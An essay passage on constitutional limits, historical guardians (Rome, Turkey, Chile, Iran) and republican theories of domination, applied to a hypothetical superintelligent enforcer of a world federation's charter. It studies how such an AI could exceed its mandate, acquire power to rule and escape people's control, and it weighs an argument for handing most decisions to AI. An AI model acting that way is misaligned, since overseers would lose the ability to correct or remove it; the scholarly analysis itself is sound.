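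In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and changed the terms on which kings ruled. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to alter a loan, and Parliament represented people with money to lend. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside a tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The subscribers to one such loan formed the Bank of England in 1694. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts, so a government that missed payments on an old loan would have had trouble drawing on a new one.

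The government owed about £1 million in 1688, £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720, when its debt roughly equaled the country's yearly output. It paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loans, in 1693 and early 1694, between 6 and 8 percent later in the decade, and 3 percent by the 1730s. At 14 percent, interest on the 1720 debt would have been about £7.6 million a year, more than the government's entire spending.

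North and Weingast also explain why the king kept the bargain. Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, so its threat to remove another was believable. In return for accepting limits, William got regular taxes and could fight a major war against France. The bargain was a self-enforcing constitution of the kind Weingast later modelled, and it depended on a rough balance of force. North and Weingast think England's future would very likely have been different if it had had a standing army, because the Crown would have controlled it.

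### The price of credit and the amount

Economic historians have disputed the evidence from interest rates. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates rose and fell with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions abroad mattered a good deal. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of European countries that protected property rights less well, and its debt per head stayed below Holland's until about 1780. The paper concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

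Credit in London was also getting cheaper long before the new constitution. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, reconstructed the interest rates that the city's government paid on its borrowing and found that they fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century. Rates elsewhere in Europe followed a similar pattern.

The political scientist Gary Cox replied that the amount lent is better evidence than the interest rate. A high rate makes default more tempting, so lenders who distrust a king mostly respond by lending him little, or only for a short time. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £1.2 million of it in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Short-term rates improved much less, from 10 percent to between 7 and 9.

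Cox seems right about which evidence matters more. Part of the increase came from William's war, since a government at war wants to borrow more, but the Stuarts had also been desperate for money and had found no voluntary long-term lenders. Holmes's claim about trust therefore holds in a modest form. The limits let the English state borrow sums it could not borrow before, but interest rates took decades to fall and may have fallen for other reasons. If rival states are as slow to trust as lenders were, the members of the federation would not dismantle their missiles in the year their charter took effect.

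Cox and North and Weingast also disagree about what restrained the king. Cox thinks the threat to depose him was too dangerous and costly to be much use. Parliament's everyday weapon was to grant taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but Parliament gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. Suppose a king receives T a year from taxes that will lapse in n years unless Parliament renews them, and P a year from permanent ones. Cox measures the threat to his income as

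T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T),

where r is the rate at which the king discounts the future. If half of his income can lapse and r is 10 percent, the threat is worth 45 percent of his income when the deadline is a year away, but only 23 percent when it is eight years away. By this measure, Parliament could threaten about 7 percent of James's income early in his reign and 69 percent of William's.

Even this threat was awkward to carry out, because cutting off money while troops were in the field could lose the war. Parliament eventually learned to force out a minister instead, which let it punish the Crown mildly without risking civil war or defeat abroad each time. A superintelligence with its own power stations and factories would have a T of zero and no ministers to force out.

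The English case is better evidence that limits can strengthen a state than that they help a people govern itself. Most English people had no vote, and the limits made the government better able to tax them and send them to war. Testing whether limits protect democracy requires evidence from democracies.

### Courts without soldiers

Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, examined 163 countries between 1960 and 2000. They found that established independent courts prevented slides toward authoritarian rule and helped keep undemocratic regimes from collapsing. New courts, however, were associated with more collapses in both democratic and undemocratic countries. It is hard to tell whether the new courts provoked their governments or whether countries already in trouble were more likely to create them.

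The measure of judicial independence in that study came partly from the same index as its measure of democracy, which could make the two look more closely connected than they are. Reenock, Staton and Radean (2013) avoided this overlap in *Legal Institutions and Democratic Survival*. They followed about 130 periods of democracy between 1961 and 2000, about 40 of which ended in breakdown, and estimated how features of a country changed its risk of breakdown in any year. One feature was how well institutions protected property from the state, measured by the share of money that people kept in banks rather than as cash. People who expect the state to take their savings will be reluctant to leave them in a bank.

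The size of the effect depended heavily on wealth. Where income was about $1,000 per head, an improvement of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between countries, was associated with about 10 more years of expected democratic life. At about $3,000 per head, it was associated with nearly 40 more years. In the very poorest democracies, Reenock and colleagues found no reliable effect. They found the same pattern when they replaced the banking measure with a separate measure of judicial independence. Causation might also run the other way, with people taking their money out of banks because they expect democracy to collapse. The results held when the researchers used banking figures from up to three years earlier, but this only partly addresses that possibility.

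Reenock and colleagues explain the difference by what courts can do without an army. Rich and poor have to accept a compromise over taxes and spending, and each suspects the other of cheating. A court that belongs to neither side can tell them whether the government has broken the compromise, and a public ruling helps people act together against a breach. In very poor countries there may be no compromise that both sides prefer to fighting, in which case a court has nothing to protect. On this account, citizens enforce the compromise after judges identify a breach, much as the farmers and merchants could deter a ruler only if both recognized the same act as a breach.

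But democracy may also protect courts. *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (Staton, Reenock and colleagues, 2018) found that judges' actual independence rises steeply for about twenty years after a country becomes democratic and keeps rising for another thirty or more, while formal guarantees hardly change. It also compared countries that adopted a new guarantee, such as life terms or protected salaries for judges, with similar countries that did not, and found no effect on judges' actual independence. Countries adopted each guarantee only 6 to 18 times, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. Still, the findings fit the difference between old and new courts, and suggest that a country cannot get a strong court just by writing one into its constitution.

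The most sceptical result comes from van Lit (2026). *Autocratic Counterfactuals* examines 50 episodes in which elected leaders began to dismantle democracy. It makes 21 comparisons with similar countries where this did not happen, each isolating a single factor. Lower ideological polarization consistently made such an episode less likely, and no single formal institution had a comparable effect. The design provides little evidence about institutions that work only in combination, which may well include courts. According to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), leaders are more likely to attack judges once they have weakened the other bodies that oversee them.

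Gamboa, García-Holgado and González-Ocantos (2024), in *Courts against backsliding*, describe high courts in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico that helped to slow leaders with authoritarian aims. But when Poland's constitutional court ruled against a new government's changes to the court in 2015, the government refused to publish the decision and soon cut the court's budget by about a tenth. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, associate judicial constraints with democratic resilience, but find that once a decline has begun, only one democracy in five avoids breakdown. Judges have even helped to bring democracies down. In Chile in 1973 and Honduras in 2009, conflicts between the supreme court and the president gave coup leaders a legal excuse.

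A backstop would not share the Polish court's weakness, because no government could ignore it. But Staton and colleagues think some defiance is healthy. In their model, an independent court makes leaders more careful about seeming to break the rules and makes their opponents less aggressive in policing them, but only if the court accepts that leaders will sometimes disobey. A leader who defies a ruling when doing so will hurt him may be showing that he has a serious reason. A president facing a backstop could not send this signal, because he could not disobey.

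### Rome's dictators

Some countries have given final authority to a guardian whom ordinary citizens could not easily defy. The Roman dictator, the Turkish army, the Chilean armed forces and Iran's Guardian Council differ greatly, but they can be compared by what they were meant to prevent, whether the people could overrule or remove them, whether their mandates grew, and how their roles ended.

The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with invasion and civil disorder. It normally had two consuls, each able to block the other, which protected Romans from abuse by either one but could be fatal in a crisis. A consul therefore named a single commander, usually on the Senate's advice, for a stated task and for at most six months. Livy reports that Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. Voters had no regular way to dismiss a dictator, but they could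 reduce his authority. In 217 BC, when Fabius Maximus kept avoiding battle with Hannibal, an assembly gave his impatient deputy equal command.

Romans also met the problem of an enforcer that interprets its own instructions. In Livy's account of 314 BC, the dictator Gaius Maenius was assigned to investigate conspiracies at Capua, a city south of Rome. His inquiry then moved to Rome on the argument that the Senate's order covered anyone who had conspired against the state anywhere. The nobles he threatened accused him in turn, and he resigned to stand trial and was acquitted. The expansion failed because a dictator returned to being a citizen among people he had angered.

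After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after winning a civil war, and held it with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone was free to kill, rewrote the constitution, and then retired. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Senators murdered him within weeks, and a law proposed by Mark Antony abolished the office.

A Roman dictator of the fifth century BC led citizens who expected to go home to their farms after the campaign and would probably not have followed him against Rome. Sulla held the same title, but his men had served under him for years and depended on him for land. This contrast is some of the best historical evidence that the guardian's strength matters, although by Sulla's time Rome had also acquired an empire and suffered decades of political violence, either of which might have ruined the old dictatorship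 anyway.

### Turkey's officers

Turkish officers regarded themselves as guardians of the secular republic Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded in 1923. The law governing the armed forces required them to protect the republic, and they took this to include protecting it from elected governments. In 1960 they overthrew Adnan Menderes, and the new regime hanged him and two of his ministers. In 1971 the commanders needed only a memorandum to make the prime minister resign. In 1980 the officers dissolved parliament, banned the political parties and ruled for three years. In 1997 they forced out a coalition led by the Islamist Necmettin Erbakan without taking power themselves.

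Voters could not remove the officers, but in 1965 and 1983 they elected parties that the officers had not favoured. Meanwhile, the officers enlarged their formal role. The constitution of 1961 created a National Security Council in which commanders advised the cabinet, and the constitution of 1982 required the cabinet to give the council's decisions priority. More than 90 percent of voters approved the 1982 constitution, but the military government had banned campaigning against it. The officers also broadened their idea of what threatened the republic, and by 1997 the council was demanding changes to religious schooling.

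The military's role ended gradually, first through outside incentives and then through the government's open defiance. Turkey wanted to join the European Union, and reforms between 2001 and 2003 reduced the council to an advisory body under civilian control. In 2007 the general staff published a warning while parliament was choosing a president. The government called an early election, won it and installed its candidate. In 2013 parliament rewrote the law on the armed forces to focus on threats from abroad. When part of the army attempted a coup in 2016, crowds, police and loyal troops defeated it.

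Turkey's democracy was still insecure after military guardianship ended. After the failed coup, the elected government dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors and jailed many journalists. A people that removes its guardian can find that nothing else restrains its rulers. A federation would face the same danger if it retired its backstop after letting its own precautions decay.

### Chile's armed forces

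Chile's military overthrew the country's elected Marxist president, Salvador Allende, in 1973. Augusto Pinochet's military government then wrote the constitution of 1980 to prevent a return of the Marxist left, and made the armed forces guarantors of the "institutional order". Chileans approved the constitution in a plebiscite, but the regime held it under emergency rule and without an electoral register, so the result is very weak evidence of what they wanted.

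When elected government returned in 1990, the guardian had well-protected powers. A president could not dismiss the commanders of the armed services on his own authority. Nine of the 47 senators were appointed, including four retired commanders chosen by the National Security Council, where commanders held half the seats, so the guardian's supporters had votes on whether to change its role. The armed forces also received a fixed share of the state copper company's export sales, which made them less dependent on the annual budget. The armed forces therefore had a large P, in Cox's terms.

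The military's constitutional mandate to guarantee the institutional order didn't grow after 1990, but Pinochet, who stayed on as army commander, used his position for private ends. In 1993, after investigators reopened a case about army payments to his son, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace, putting pressure on elected institutions to protect his family.

Chileans removed the guardian in stages. The constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether Pinochet should rule for another eight years, and about 55 percent voted no. He might have tried to ignore the result, but the air force commander publicly acknowledged it that night, and the other services did not support overturning it. Negotiated amendments in 1989 gave civilians equal weight on the security council. Pinochet gave up the army command in 1998, and British police arrested him in London later that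 year. In 2005, seventeen years after the plebiscite, Congress abolished the appointed senators, let presidents dismiss commanders and made the security council purely advisory.

### Iran's Guardian Council

Iran's Guardian Council belongs to a state whose armed forces answer to the Supreme Leader, though it has no troops of its own. The 1979 constitution, which followed the Islamic Revolution, created the council to stop parliament from passing laws contrary to Islam or the constitution. The Leader appoints six clerics to it. He also appoints the head of the judiciary, who nominates the jurists from whom parliament chooses the other six members.

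The council was created to review laws, but its mandate grew through interpretation. The constitution gave it "supervision" of elections and the final say on what the constitution means. In 1991 the council ruled that supervision included the power to approve or reject candidates. Before the 2004 parliamentary election it excluded more than 2,000 would-be candidates, including about 80 sitting members, and in 2024 it let six of 80 applicants run for president.

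Other institutions can overrule the Guardian Council, but voters can't. In 1988 the Leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, set up another appointed body to settle the council's disputes with parliament. When President Mohammad Khatami and a reformist parliament passed a bill to curb the council's power over candidates, the council itself reviewed and rejected it. Only the Leader can start the process of amending the constitution. Forty-five years after its creation, the council was still deciding who could stand for president, and voters had no way to end that role through elections.

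If the federation's backstop had to approve amendments to its own charter, it would be in the same position. So the federation would have to keep amendments outside the backstop's mandate, even when the backstop sincerely believed an amendment would endanger everyone.

### What four guardians can show

These four histories can establish that some things are possible. Rome shows that, over about three centuries, a people can repeatedly lend a commander great power and get it back. Iran shows that an interpreter can turn a power to supervise into a power to choose. Chile shows that a people can legally dismantle a guardian, even one that wrote the rules for its own removal.

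These four cases cannot show how often guardians enlarge their own roles. The officers in Turkey and the council in Iran plainly did, but two out of four is weak evidence. Even if only a quarter of all guardians did so, a random choice of four would include at least two of them about 26 percent of the time. These cases are not a random sample either. Historians write about guardians that staged coups or blocked popular reforms, and a guardian that had no occasion to act for fifty years would attract little attention.

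The comparison is also unfair to the federation because none of the four arrangements was freely chosen by citizens who were equals. In Turkey and Chile, the guardians wrote the constitutions that empowered them and then asked for approval under military rule. Iranians voted on their constitution during a revolution. Rome's dictatorship came from its ordinary institutions, which wealthy families dominated. A people that had freely adopted a guardian might watch it more closely, or might trust it too much because it had chosen the guardian itself.

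Changes within each country are more informative than comparisons between countries, because more stays the same. In Turkey, Chile and Rome, the guardian became easier to restrain when it depended more on other people. The Turkish generals' warning of 2007 failed against a government with strong support, while Sulla succeeded with an army of his own. These cases support the claim that strength matters, but not that it alone decides the outcome. Iran's Guardian Council, for example, had no army and kept its position because those who controlled the army wanted it to.

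### What a superintelligence would lack

An artificial guardian might lack some of the human guardians' faults. Pinochet had a son to protect, and Turkish officers had careers and a privileged position in the state. A superintelligence built only to carry out its charter would have no relatives and no fear of prosecution, provided its makers gave it the aims they intended.

A narrow mandate would also help. The modern guardians enforced phrases such as "the republic", "the institutional order" and "Islam", which could cover almost any political dispute, while the federation's charter lists only three acts. Human guardians can have narrow mandates too, so this advantage comes from the charter rather than the machine. Maenius had a narrow mandate and still found an argument for exceeding it.

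Greater knowledge in an enforcer would probably help less than one might expect. The political theorist Robert Dahl, whom Rost discusses, argued that no identifiable group of people had ever shown the competence that guardianship demands. Rost observes that a superintelligence might appear to have the necessary knowledge, which would show whether Dahl's objection rests on human limitations or on guardianship itself. The modern cases suggest that much of the trouble did not come from a lack of knowledge. A lack of information about Erbakan was not why the Turkish generals removed him, and the Guardian Council did not need better information to know that voters wanted the candidates it excluded.

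Where a superintelligence would be a worse enforcer than humans, the reason is mostly that it would lack human weaknesses that worked as safeguards. Pinochet grew old and had to retire. The Chilean air force commander broke ranks on the night of the plebiscite. Turkish soldiers in 2016 faced police, other soldiers and their fellow citizens. A single superintelligence would not age, need soldiers or have colleagues who might refuse to go along. Without factions, it would act more consistently, whether it was obeying a good charter or exceeding it.

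Outsiders also had some leverage over the human guardians. The European Union could offer Turkey membership, and Britain could arrest Pinochet when he travelled there for medical treatment. A backstop for a world federation would face no foreign governments that could apply such pressure. Rost warns that domestic overseers would also be in a weak position, since a superintelligence might understand them far better than they understood it.

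Rome's early dictatorship is the most encouraging of the four precedents, and its narrow task and short term are easy to write into a charter. But a dictator also had a personal reason to step down, because after six months he would be an ordinary senator again, with sons who needed allies and neighbours who remembered what he had done. A superintelligence would have no private life to return to, so the federation would again have to rely only on the superintelligence's aims.

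## Whether a benevolent superior leaves a people free

Suppose the superintelligence's aims are exactly what the federation hoped for. For three centuries the backstop blocks the three acts and does nothing else, and it would stand down if the assembly told it to. Citizens vote, pass laws and remove bad governments as before. On the common view that people are free so long as nobody interferes with them, they have lost almost nothing. On an older view, which goes back to republican Rome, they have lost more, because their freedom also depends on what the backstop could do if it wanted to.

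### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) starts from the Roman word *dominatio*, a slave's dependence on a master's will. A slave whose master let him do as he liked was still a slave, because he acted by permission. Domination in this sense means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving someone about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these.

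Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire people for speaking about politics but lets them speak freely at election time. The employees have latitude but not liberty, because the employer still decides whether they may speak. Pettit is mainly concerned with this kind of power over the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks everyone should be secure enough in these liberties to pass the "eyeball test", which means they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to their power. Law need not provide all of this security, since the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

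In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) applies the same reasoning to governments. In 1766 the British Parliament gave in to American protests and repealed the Stamp Tax imposed by the Stamp Act. At the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the colonies. The colonists had the policy they wanted, but they were enraged that they had it only with Parliament's permission.

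A benevolent ruler may be kind only because he wants historians to praise him. A virtuous ruler is more reliable because he would stay kind without that incentive. Pettit thinks a virtuous ruler would still dominate his subjects, because he could become corrupt or have a weak moment. Pettit concedes that this objection would lose its force against rulers who could not lose their virtue or act against it, but he calls the idea of such rulers fantastical. The idea is fantastical for human beings, but it describes fairly well what the designers of a backstop would be trying to build.

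Pettit also considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He dismisses it mainly because no robot could keep the law up to date as technology changed and people came to see their interests differently. That is a good reason not to let a robot write the laws, but it hardly applies to a backstop that enforces three prohibitions.

### Sparrow's argument

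In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's account to explain what is wrong with this even for the lucky. His argument has four premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. They are free only if nothing dominates them.
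3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, even if it never does.
4. A superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, however friendly it was.

It follows that people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist. The second and third premises come from Pettit. Someone interferes arbitrarily when they interfere as they please, without having to respect the interests of the people affected as those people see them. Sparrow spends most of his effort defending the fourth premise against several proposals for making a superintelligence's power harmless to freedom.

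One proposal is that a superintelligence would interfere only for people's good. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator. Another is that it would ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, if its reasons don't convince them. Writers on superintelligence mostly assume that nobody could overthrow one.

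A third proposal is a guarantee that the machine will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks people would be at the machine's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the machine were designed so that it could never want to act against them. He doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent, or that anybody could impose them on a superintelligence. He also worries that its fixed idea of people's interests would come to differ from their own.

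A machine that is guaranteed never to want something differs very little from one that cannot want it, because a real guarantee would have to rest on something that ruled the desire out. Sparrow says freedom requires the desire to be ruled out in this way. His disagreement with the defenders of a backstop is therefore partly about whether anyone could build such a machine and know that they had. This practical objection is strong, since no test can show for certain what an enforcer would do when it mattered. His worry about fixed aims is weaker here, because a ban on starting a nuclear war will go out of date more slowly than a general conception of human interests.

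Sparrow also allows that people might be right, in some circumstances, to agree to become an AI's pets. He insists only that they recognize this as a threat and admit that they would be giving up their freedom. A people facing extinction may well be in such circumstances, and could build the backstop while accepting everything Sparrow says about domination.

### God and the first premise

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) asks what happens if God takes the place of the superintelligence. It uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God's goodness no more limits his power than the machine's friendliness limits the machine's. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove him if they disagreed, and nobody could face him as an equal. So anyone whom Sparrow persuades should apparently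 also hope that God does not exist.

Luck also uses the comparison to answer one of Sparrow's doubts. Most people who believe in a perfectly good God think of him as an agent even though he cannot desire evil, so a machine that could not desire to harm people might be an agent too.

Many people will be unwilling to hope that there is no God, but some atheists will not mind, so the comparison is no objection for them. The comparison is also incomplete, because people would choose to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody chooses whether God exists. Someone could accept a master who already exists and still think it wrong to create a new one.

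Luck also attacks the first premise, that people should want to be free, without disputing the claims about domination. He imagines that humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilization that might one day threaten its luxuries. The superintelligence saves the aliens if it can act against human interests; otherwise they die. Luck thinks the future in which they are saved is plainly better, and concludes that people should want only "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

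Luck finds support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on parents, who have a good deal of uncontrolled power over their children. Gheaus argues that removing all of it would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy, which matter more than freedom from that power. Luck uses this to argue that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

The story about the aliens shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters. But Luck accepts that the people in it are less free. He and Sparrow therefore agree that a people loses freedom under a benevolent superior, but disagree about whether the loss is worth bearing.

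Luck also says that terrorists and rogue states should arguably be dominated if nothing else will stop them from committing an atrocity. On Pettit's view, a law against terrorism can stop terrorists without dominating them if they share control of the law equally with other citizens. The aliens are a special case because they and humanity have no common law. The people a backstop protects and the people it stops belong to the same federation. Ordinary law could in principle handle the matter, and the federation turns to a superintelligence only because ordinary law may be too slow.

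### Four cases of superior power

Sparrow's argument leaves some doubt about what makes the superintelligence a master. It might be the size of its power, people's lack of control over that power, or how it gained that power. Comparing cases that differ in these respects helps to decide which it is.

If people dominate anyone whom they could overpower by joining together, then every captain is dominated by his crew. Ulysses's crew outnumbered him and could have overpowered him even before they tied him to the mast. Once he was tied, they could have left him there until he starved. Later in the same book of the *Odyssey*, Eurylochus, who had helped add more rope, persuades the others to kill the cattle of the Sun god, although Ulysses had made them swear not to.

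The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans must accept that domination is everywhere, because other people could always band together against any one person. In his 2026 paper, Pettit replies by distinguishing a power that some agent has now from a power that an agent might come to have. Strangers who could rob someone if they organized are not yet an agent able to do it. They become one when each knows that the others would back him up.

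Pettit adds that some groups can act together only on plans they already have. Life-savers on a beach know what to do when a swimmer has a cramp or drifts toward rocks, but they have no plan for running the swimmer's life. They would dominate swimmers if, for instance, they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Ulysses's crew were much like the life-savers while he was tied to the mast. They had one plan for when he begged to be released and another for when the song ended. He had set the terms himself, and the crew still needed him as captain afterwards to get them home.

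A patient who signs an advance directive states, while she is competent, which treatments she would refuse if she became unable to decide. Once she is unconscious, her doctors have almost complete power over her and she has no control over them. A doctor who respects the directive is still hardly her master, partly because she signed it, but her signature alone would not protect her for long. Relatives can read the directive, other doctors can object, and a court can order the hospital to comply. They can exercise control on her behalf because her doctors are not much more capable than they are.

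An advance directive is also a poor analogy for a backstop because it takes effect when the patient can no longer decide, and she can normally revoke it while she is competent. The federation's citizens would be competent, so an enforcer that upheld their earlier decision over their present one would be treating them as incapacitated.

New Zealand has no nuclear weapons, and several states that have them could destroy its cities within an hour. New Zealanders never agreed to this and have no vote in those states. Most people would still say that New Zealanders govern themselves. If raw power were enough for domination, most of the world's peoples would already be unfree, and a backstop would make them little less free than they are now.

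Part of the explanation is that a state can use nuclear weapons to kill or threaten a people, but not to run its schools or choose its judges. Other nuclear states also restrain it, though imperfectly, and a country that gives way to nuclear threats does seem to be dominated to some extent. This helps the case for a backstop, because an enforcer that reliably blocked every launch would free small countries from several powers they cannot control. But it would also replace several rivals that restrain one another with a single power that nothing restrains and that could interfere in anything.

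The federation's charter makes its backstop look like the life-savers, since it lists three dangers and allows a response to each. The resemblance is closest for a missile launch. When the backstop decides whether anyone could ever recall a self-replicating machine, it comes closer to deciding who is fit to swim. Life-savers also could not take over the town even if they wanted to, whereas a superintelligence can make a plan for almost any purpose and is confined to a few plans only by its charter.

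On Pettit's distinction, whether the enforcer dominates people now depends on what it could already do. If it controlled only some sensors and interceptors, and would need years to acquire the means of ruling, domination would be a future danger, and how worrying it was would depend on how probable it was. If it could acquire those means whenever it wanted, it would already have the power to rule, and so would dominate people now. An enforcer fast and capable enough to wait until the last moment would probably have that power already.

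### The kind of control that matters

Of the three explanations, lack of control fits the cases best. If raw power were enough to make someone a master, too many relationships would count as domination, including every doctor's with a patient under anaesthetic. Control also explains why the crew and the doctors are not masters, and why the nuclear powers are only partly masters.

Sparrow's standard of control, the ability to overthrow whoever holds power, may be too strict. Few parliaments could defeat their own army, but they control it because soldiers obey. If obedience is enough for a parliament to control its army, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a people to control the backstop, which would obey in much the same way.

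A general needs helpers, who may refuse, but a superintelligence does not. A parliament would therefore lose control only if most of the many people it relies on changed their minds, whereas a federation with a backstop relies on the will of the superintelligence alone. According to Rost, a formal override is insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to use it. In that case, Kis's control condition would hold only as long as the enforcer chose to respect it.

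Even so, the comparison with pets understates the federation's control. A kind owner decides what is good for the dog, whereas the backstop in the example reliably does what the assembly votes for on the matters in its charter, whichever way the vote goes, even if it thinks the result unwise. This gives the federation a real form of control, which lacks only security against a change in the backstop's aims. Citizens under such a backstop would be considerably freer than a benevolent despot's subjects, but less free than citizens who could enforce their own decisions.

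Pettit also proposes a test for citizens on the losing side of a decision. Someone who objects to a new prison near her house should have reason to think that the decision was just tough luck, and that a properly working system would have made it even if no official had been hostile to her. The engineers whom the backstop forbids to release their machines could think this if they had an equal share in controlling the charter and could contest the ruling. If they could not understand the backstop's reasons, they would have to trust that it was not hostile to them.

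Kolodny would find the federation less troubling. His main complaint is about subordination, which means ranking beneath another natural person, and neither a state nor an artificial system can be anyone's superior in this sense. On that view, citizens should worry chiefly about the people who direct the backstop. But Pettit points out that Kolodny's view makes some problems too easy to solve. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, Torvald could solve it by having good will toward her and regretting his power. Even then, Nora would have reason to want the law changed.

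### Consent and selling oneself

Unlike a dog or a conquered province, the federation's people chose their enforcer by vote. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) explains why this may not be enough to leave them free. Mill thought that society should generally leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he would not enforce a contract by which someone sold himself into slavery. He argued that we respect a person's voluntary choices for the sake of his liberty. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so respect for it cannot require that he be "free not to be free", and it gives no reason to hold him to the sale.

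This argument supports the ban on risking extinction in the federation's charter. Extinction, like slavery, ends all later choices, so the ban takes away nothing that Mill's principle protects. But if the charter also makes the enforcer impossible to remove, the argument counts against that part, because the people gives up its future freedom over a matter it might reasonably want to reconsider. Mill also doubted whether any commitment, except those about money, should be irrevocable.

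Legally, the federation has given up very little, since it keeps control of taxes, schools, borders and elections. Similarly, someone who hires an invincible bodyguard to keep him from three suicidal acts has not sold himself into slavery. But if he can never dismiss the bodyguard, everything else he does depends on the bodyguard continuing to respect the contract, and having signed it gives him no protection.

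The share of people who have consented also shrinks over time. If 80 percent of adults approve the charter, only about 40 percent of living adults will have agreed to it once half the voters have died and new adults have replaced them, and eventually none will have. (This assumes that supporters and opponents die at the same rate and that the population stays the same size.) Staying in the federation cannot count as agreement, because dissenters would have nowhere outside a world federation to move. Pettit thinks that an existing state is not to blame for this kind of confinement, since history has left everyone under some state. A backstop would be harder to excuse on these grounds, because particular people would have decided to build it.

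Regular votes to renew the charter would let each generation take part. But they would matter only if a vote against renewal would end the arrangement, and then their value would come mostly from the power to end it. Pettit accordingly holds that a legitimate state needs its citizens to share equally in controlling what it does, but does not need each citizen's consent. How the enforcer got its power therefore matters less than it first seems, although a free vote is much better evidence than a coup of what people want.

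### If the superior really does decide better

Republican theorists assume that being subject to another's will is bad even when the other is wiser. Defenders of guardianship deny this. Robert Dahl, a critic of guardianship, wrote in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that guardians would need technical knowledge, a sound grasp of what is good for people, and the virtue to pursue it. Dahl thought that experts know too narrow a field to rule well, and that science cannot settle the trade-offs between risks and benefits in large decisions. He also thought that power tends to corrupt.

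A superintelligence that was expert in every field and had no private interests might escape much of this criticism. Dahl's own work also makes democracy look less attractive on the matters a backstop would handle. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect already left decisions about nuclear war to a small group they did not control. If guardians already make those decisions, it seems reasonable to want better guardians.

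Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further and proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once people have strong evidence that the systems are aligned, good at philosophy, stable in their preferences and willing to revise their values for good reasons. The essay argues that such systems could be more virtuous than any politician, because their makers, unlike evolution, would be trying to make them good. They would also be more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that move too quickly for human deliberation.

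The essay answers the complaint about disenfranchisement by arguing that a way of deciding may be valuable only for the quality of its decisions. It argues that nobody thinks uninformed people must have a say in which cancer treatments to develop, and that representative democracy already hands most decisions to others. It compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. It also argues that if most future minds are digital, keeping humans in power may disenfranchise far more beings than it protects.

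This challenge is serious because someone who refuses a reliably better decision about a plague in order to keep control asks other people to accept a higher risk of death for the sake of his political status. Sparrow's reply that they would be pets under a benevolent superior may not persuade them.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because chess players already know what counts as winning, while a people must decide what it is trying to achieve as well as how to achieve it. The essay predicts that sufficiently reflective systems will find the right answers to moral questions if there are any, and otherwise work out a fair compromise. Its sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build systems able to find the right answers. Representatives are also a poor precedent, since voters can remove them.

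Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay under a pseudonym, partly accepts this last point. If the handoff came early, he would want a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, by which people could take power back. In a podcast from Forethought, the research organization whose newsletter carried the essay, he discusses whether people should keep this option or "tie ourselves to the mast". Ulysses expected to be untied and to take command again, so the image fits badly for people who hand over most important decisions for good.

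Even if the essay is right about who decides better, it defends rule by AI, whereas Holmes argued that limits can help a people govern itself. His argument fails if the people stops governing. The essay openly says that the best future would leave humans disempowered in some sense. A people in that future might be safer, kinder and happier than any before it, but its constitution would not be an enabling constraint on its self-government.

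Judging the enforcer only by the quality of its decisions also removes the reason for keeping its mandate narrow. If good decisions were all that mattered, the superintelligence should take over public health, the economy, and everything else it could do better than the federation. The federation values making its own decisions, including bad ones, which is why it confines the superintelligence to three acts. A people that values this also has reason to mind that its enforcer could take those decisions away.

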